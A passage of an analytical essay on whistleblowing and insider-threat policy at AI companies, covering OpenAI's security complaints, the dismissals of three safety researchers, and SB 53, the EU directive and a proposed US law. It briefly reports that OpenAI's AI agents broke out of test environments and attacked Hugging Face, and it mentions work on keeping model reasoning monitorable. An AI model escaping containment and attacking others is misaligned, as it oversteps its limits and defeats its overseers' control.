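Welch and Stubben also found, in a 2020 article on the same kind of data, that companies confirmed second-hand reports almost 50% more often than first-hand ones. This seems to conflict with HSToday's warning that second-hand information leads to more errors. But many first-hand reports come from people complaining about their own treatment, and these are often one person's word against another's. Someone who passes on a colleague's story has usually decided that it matters. For spying, HSToday's warning is probably the better guide,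 since a rumour about an engineer's foreign friends can pass through several people, none of whom saw anything.

The evidence on confidentiality for insider threats in particular is thin. Companies told INSA that staff reported more suspicious incidents after the companies set up confidential programmes. They gave no figures, and none is known to have compared similar offices with and without such a programme. INSA also had trouble finding participants, partly because companies feared that their employees would feel mistrusted, so the 13 that agreed may have been unusually proud of their programmes. The reported increase is plausible, since people cite fear of exposure as one reason for staying silent. But the extra reports are useful only if enough of them are correct, and the companies didn't say how many were.

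### What AI companies tell their staff

In mid-2025, five of the six leading AI companies that campaigners had approached did not publish their whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI Companies*, the public appeal that began the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign. More than 30 organisations supported the appeal. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

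OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report possible misconduct even if they aren't sure that it qualifies, because early reports help the company fix problems before they grow. Under the policy, contractors should normally tell their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. This could delay a warning about a contractor, because the warning would first go to a firm that has an interest in keeping its contract. OpenAI's board also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024.

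Google DeepMind took a middle position, in which outsiders can read the general principles but not the procedures that determine who learns a reporter's name. In its answers to a company survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it cited Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but expected to share more soon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It had publicly described three channels through which staff could raise AI safety concerns, with confidentiality to protect them from retaliation. It also told the institute who was covered and how it protected the identities of people who report. One employee has described an anonymous platform, run by another company, for reporting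 breaches of Anthropic's safety policy. Current and former staff can reach it from a personal device. The employee had to search for the internal link and then added easier names for it.

When companies publish their reporting policy, staff and applicants can read the terms before they need them. Publication doesn't show that the system works, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative says its company ratings judge only transparency. To judge effectiveness, it wants companies to track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. As part of a review with the evaluator METR, Anthropic informally shared some figures on how much staff use its system, but it has not committed to doing so regularly. For reports about colleagues, companies should also track how many accused employees they cleared and how long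 that took, because a survey of reporters wouldn't measure the harm to the accused.

These policies are mostly about whistleblowing, and they don't clearly separate security from safety. OpenAI covers misconduct and AI safety concerns in one policy, but under separate headings. A colleague stealing code is clearly misconduct, but a poorly secured code repository is harder to classify, because nobody may have broken a rule and the danger lies in what a thief could do with the code. If staff have to choose the right category before their report is considered, some warnings will go to people who can't act on them. It would be simpler to let staff describe the problem and have the recipients classify it.

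### Years of warnings about security at OpenAI

In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had complained to the company's leaders for years about weak security. The story, carried by AsiaOne, relies mainly on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said the warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and reached top executives and the board. Some of the employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

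The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Their main example was the single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and tangled structure may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and on the messaging service Slack, where some staff feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information.

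Another complaint was that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews, according to three sources cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically.

OpenAI denies that it neglected security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and that its recent actions show its security programme identifying risks and responding to them. The company said that the shared repository contains only part of its code and does not include the critical details of its models or their weights. It said it has separate repositories for sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that it had restricted access to such work. OpenAI has also put a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux,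 in charge of securing its internal systems, and on 2 November it announced a new round of security tests with an outside firm.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Reuters' sources described years of practice and OpenAI mostly described its current practice. OpenAI has also just moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, so it presumably agrees that something needed fixing. The sources did not show that any of the weaknesses led to a leak or helped Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room. Nor can we tell how many warnings OpenAI acted on, since employees whose complaints led to changes have less reason to talk to a reporter. But the worry about the repository was reasonable. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how outside security researchers reached it in less than 72 hours, starting from a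 bug in OpenAI's community forum.

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same article, summarises OpenAI's reply as a commitment to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems.

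The two employees easily reached someone with authority, but the executives who answered them also had a release date to meet. A company can avoid this by sending a copy of any such warning to someone whose job doesn't depend on the schedule, such as a board member or a safety officer with the power to delay a test.

None of these warnings was a peer report, but staff deciding whether to report a teammate will probably think of what happened the last time somebody raised a security problem. At OpenAI, they may remember a manager who sent the board a memo saying the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. According to Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*, OpenAI later fired the manager and said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns. That may be true, but a colleague who knows only about the memo and the firing can't check.

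## Whistleblowing protection and its conflict with secrecy rules

An employee who sends internal information to an outsider may be committing a security breach, making a legally protected disclosure, or just doing their job. Suppose a safety researcher e-mails someone a report on a model's dangerous behaviour. If the recipient works for a competitor, the researcher has leaked it. If the recipient is California's attorney general, state law may protect the researcher from dismissal. If the company has asked the recipient to test the model, sending the report may be part of the researcher's job.

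Software that monitors outgoing files can identify the recipient and often the content, but it can't detect whether a manager approved the transfer in a conversation.

### How a search for spies can silence staff

An insider-threat programme can unintentionally deter staff from raising concerns, because gathering evidence of a danger can look like theft. Strict access limits also mean that fewer people can see a problem that spans several projects. If a company dismisses someone for mishandling information without explaining what they did, cautious colleagues will share less, including information they are entitled to share.

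Unexplained dismissals probably deter honest staff from raising concerns more than they deter spies. A paid spy has already accepted the risk of getting caught, while a researcher who raises a concern usually gains nothing personally. If a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares thinks speaking up carries a 5% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $100,000. If a colleague's unexplained dismissal raises that estimate to 15%, the expected loss rises to $300,000.

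OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Aschenbrenner's side of the story. He had written a memo about protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the personnel department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on security and his team's loyalty.

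OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety measures for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He called this normal practice at the time. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Mowshowitz concludes that the company treated anything short of blind loyalty as a threat, but he relies on Aschenbrenner's account. The personnel department may also have been legitimately concerned about suspicion falling on Chinese colleagues, although a warning was a poor way to deal with it.

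In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

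One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Platformer criticised the signatories for offering few details. The complaint is fair, since readers need details to judge the danger, but the agreements made it risky for the signatories to give them.

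### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

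METR needed inside information to do its job. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access. Critics said that METR had too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August. An employee in Korbak's position had to decide, often quickly, what to tell the investigators. The employee had to share enough to avoid weakening the investigation, without risking the exposure of unrelated secrets.

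*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and press reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* (2026), the BBC reported that some of it was an external organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models. These descriptions could refer to different documents. An outline of the infrastructure could help an attacker, but an outsider's analysis of a model might contain nothing the outsider didn't already know.

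The three researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that nobody had investigated an incident like the Hugging Face break-in before, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. Korbak said separately that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

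Balesni's outside contacts concerned a different project. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of deception. Some new designs could make that reasoning harder to follow. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping it readable, which he could hardly do without talking to people there. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about the project, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

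Wang's explanation involves no outsider. She says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

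All three also deny giving The Information the material for its 1 September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which had raised concerns about how well people could monitor it. They point out that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This makes them less likely to be the sources but doesn't rule them out. They add that colleagues were circulating an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never put the allegation to them.

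OpenAI responded on 9 October, the day FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan over the alleged bug in its conference room. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

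The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. An authorised contact can still break a rule by sending the wrong document, and removing what seems sensitive doesn't give them permission to send the rest. The researchers' letter is also carefully worded, describing what they believed and what was normal at the time. But if OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, it had a weak basis for dismissing someone who guessed wrong. The written policies, with their dates, would settle much of this, but OpenAI has not published them.

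OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers shared, which organisation received it, or whether the same charge applied to all three, and it has kept its investigation secret. It may have good reasons, because describing a leaked document can reveal what was in it, and employers seldom discuss individual dismissals. But outsiders know the researchers' explanations in some detail and very little of OpenAI's, so the researchers' case may look stronger than it is.

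On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. But in mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organisations would assess it from the inside. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

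### The claimed chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made people at OpenAI afraid to speak and to work in ways that the company used to encourage. Wang went further and wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. They are well placed to hear what former colleagues think, but they have an interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

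The claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out after a meeting with the head of safety. Colleagues who heard about this without learning which rule he had broken couldn't tell how to avoid breaking it themselves. OpenAI could have reduced this uncertainty without revealing any secret, for example by telling staff not to send a certain kind of document to an evaluator without written approval.

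Some people kept talking, including the anonymous sources for Reuters' November story about OpenAI's security, although some of them may have left the company or spoken to Reuters before the dismissals. One might also expect employees who no longer trust the internal channel to talk anonymously to a reporter. If fear leads employees to take complaints to the press instead of their managers, the company loses both control over its secrets and the chance to fix the problem early.

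Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he spoke out, so the company could no longer dismiss him. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The letter he published when he left in September 2026 drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that his resignation was the main reason for a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating.

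The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. That week CBS News ran a video of the "Anthropic whistleblower" repeating his warning in testimony.

The press calls Coxon a whistleblower, but the reports describe a general warning about the race to build powerful AI, not a leaked document. Someone can give such a warning without revealing a secret, though an agreement not to criticize the company could still forbid it. A general warning is also harder to check than a specific claim, such as that the company skipped a safety test, but supporting a specific claim might require confidential evidence. Whistleblowing laws matter most for people who need to reveal such evidence while they still work at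 the company.

### What the laws protect

Four legal texts are the most relevant to whistleblowers at AI companies. California's whistleblower law applies to every industry, and SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, adds protections for some AI staff. The European Union's whistleblower directive now covers reports of AI Act violations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress.

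| Text | Who has protection | Subject of the disclosure | Permitted recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government, law enforcement, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Damages, court orders, a fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | As above, plus legal fees |
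| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and some people connected to them | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Internal channels, public authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation, interim court orders, immunity for necessary disclosures |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees; also contractors in the 2026 version | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security lapses | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

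SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law, which California had not done before. But the danger must involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can seldom estimate such harm in advance, and that an expected 49 deaths would seem not to qualify.

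SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. A court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although they often test models for dangerous abilities. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to the bill.

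SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to run an anonymous internal channel where employees can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the sharing requirement doesn't apply to an officer or director accused in the report. The monthly updates address a common complaint among government employees, who often never learned what happened to their reports.

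An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel with only an honest belief that something is wrong, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to win a retaliation case. LawAI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity through a leak and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

The right to sue is a stronger protection than the $10,000 fine, which is about a two-hundredth of the equity Kokotajlo risked. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because it is hard to prove that a dismissal was retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues show with a case from OpenAI. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said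 that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

Probably none of this would help Korbak, Balesni and Wang. California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press, said Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, in comments quoted by Nolan. The three researchers also mainly argue that their outside contacts were part of their work, and a whistleblower law doesn't protect employees in a dispute with their employer about what their job allowed.

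The EU directive is broader in several ways. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker can also go straight to a public authority. The directive protects disclosure to the public too, for instance when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. A worker may reveal trade secrets or break a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. LawAI adds that the directive can protect family members, which would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in many couples work in AI.

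The EU Whistleblower Directive mainly helps people who work in the EU, and it covers only breaches of EU law. A researcher in Munich who thinks a model is dangerous may have no protection if they can't connect the danger to a duty under the AI Act or another law the directive lists.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees across the United States who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and a danger would not need to involve a minimum number of deaths to qualify. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft of the Great American AI Act includes its own version of these protections. None of the proposals had become law when Sayidali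 and colleagues reviewed them in August 2026.

Lawmakers have also proposed paying whistleblowers. According to The Straits Times, a bill before the New York City Council would give them part of any fine resulting from their report. US financial regulators already pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which would not make up for the shares many AI researchers could lose.

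### Whether the laws cover a colleague's theft

California's general whistleblower law gives the clearest protection to an engineer who reports a teammate for stealing training code. Stealing trade secrets is a crime, and a state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that the law protects employees who report crimes by coworkers and contractors, not just by their employer. The engineer must have reasonable cause to suspect a violation and must report it to the authorities, a manager or someone at the company with power to investigate, such as the security team.

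Whistleblowing protection does little about the consequences that most worry people who report colleagues. It stops a manager from dismissing an engineer who reports a teammate to save a project that depends on that teammate, but it can't stop the teammate's friends from avoiding the engineer at lunch. It also does little for someone who reports only that a colleague is in debt or keeps odd hours, because neither is illegal.

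SB 53 applies more clearly when a company hides a theft. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to or removal of model weights, if this leads to death, injury, or property damage or loss. A developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to do so can tell the attorney general. The definition does not cover stolen algorithmic secrets, though they may be worth as much as the weights.

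The EU directive covers a colleague's spying only indirectly. It does not list trade secrets law among the EU laws it covers, but it does list data protection law, so a report that a colleague was copying customers' conversations could qualify for protection. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, so a report that anyone on the team could take the weights might reveal a breach by the company, though a report that one colleague had taken them might not.

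The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closest to covering both. As introduced, it protects people who report violations of federal law connected with AI development, which would probably include economic espionage by a colleague. It also protects people who report security lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board seems to be this second kind of report.

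### Ways to tell whistleblowers from leakers

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to specify how employees may work with external safety organisations. A company could list the organisations, subjects and channels it permits. Such a list would also help the company find spies. Suppose staff send 1,000 internal documents to outsiders in a year, 900 of them to approved recipients, and two of the 1,000 come from a spy. If both of the spy's documents are among the other 100, checking only those 100 raises the share of checked documents that come from a spy from 0.2% to 2%.

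A list of names would not have settled Korbak's case, because OpenAI had approved METR and still reportedly objected to how he communicated with it. The list has to specify what an approved recipient may receive and who decides in doubtful cases. A company could also leave out the organisations most likely to criticise it, so the law has to guarantee some recipients that the company can't remove. Since 2016, US law has given people immunity from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity doesn't prevent their employer from dismissing them.

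Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. The best argument for his view is that anyone can found one, including a foreign intelligence service. But independent evaluators may understand a report about a model better than a state official would, and LawAI notes that California's agencies still need specialist expertise to assess such reports. Governments could accredit a few evaluators to receive disclosures in confidence. This would exclude front organisations without leaving every technical judgement to an attorney general's office.

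Even when employees are guaranteed someone to report to, monitoring can expose them. If the company's software flags an e-mail to a regulator, the security team learns who is complaining. The company could exclude regulators' addresses from ordinary alerts, or send those alerts to an outside lawyer who is barred from revealing the employee's name. Spies would gain almost nothing from this exception, since few want to send stolen files to a regulator.

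Balesni and Aschenbrenner both say that they removed technical secrets before sharing documents. In principle, this separates whistleblowers from spies fairly well, because a whistleblower can often make the point without the secret, whereas a spy who removed it would have little left to deliver. For example, an employee could report that executives skipped a safety test without mentioning the model's design. Alfozan's alleged recordings, by contrast, contained whatever people said in the room.

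The method fails when the secret itself is the danger. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning impossible to read, nobody can explain the problem fully without disclosing something about the architecture. Authors are also poor judges of how sensitive their own documents are, since a detail that seems trivial to a safety researcher may reveal to a competitor which approach works. A second person could check each document before it goes out, but should not be able to block a report to the authorities. When a danger can't be separated from a secret, the full version should go to a recipient with a legal duty to keep it confidential.

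Someone outside OpenAI's chain of command could review dismissals. The reviewer could read the documents that the company can't publish, compare them with the policies in force at the time, and find out whether other employees had done the same thing without punishment. The reviewer could also check when Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, which a support ticket should show. In Korbak's case, the reviewer could ask METR what it received. OpenAI could then publish the conclusion without revealing the secrets.

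The US government has used a version of this since 2012. Intelligence employees who believe their agency revoked their security clearance because they reported wrongdoing can appeal to its inspector general, and then to a panel of inspectors general from other agencies. The panel can only recommend a remedy, so the agency's head can refuse it. A company's review would have a similar weakness unless the company agreed in advance to accept the result.

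Review should not slow the response to a real spy. A company can cut off a suspect's access within minutes and still keep paying them, and let their shares vest, until the reviewer reports. If that takes a month for an engineer who earns $600,000 a year in salary and shares, the company pays $50,000, which is small compared with the harm of keeping a spy or teaching a whole safety team to stay quiet. Without knowing anyone's motive, the reviewer can still decide whether a rule existed, whether the employee knew about it and whether the company applied it equally.
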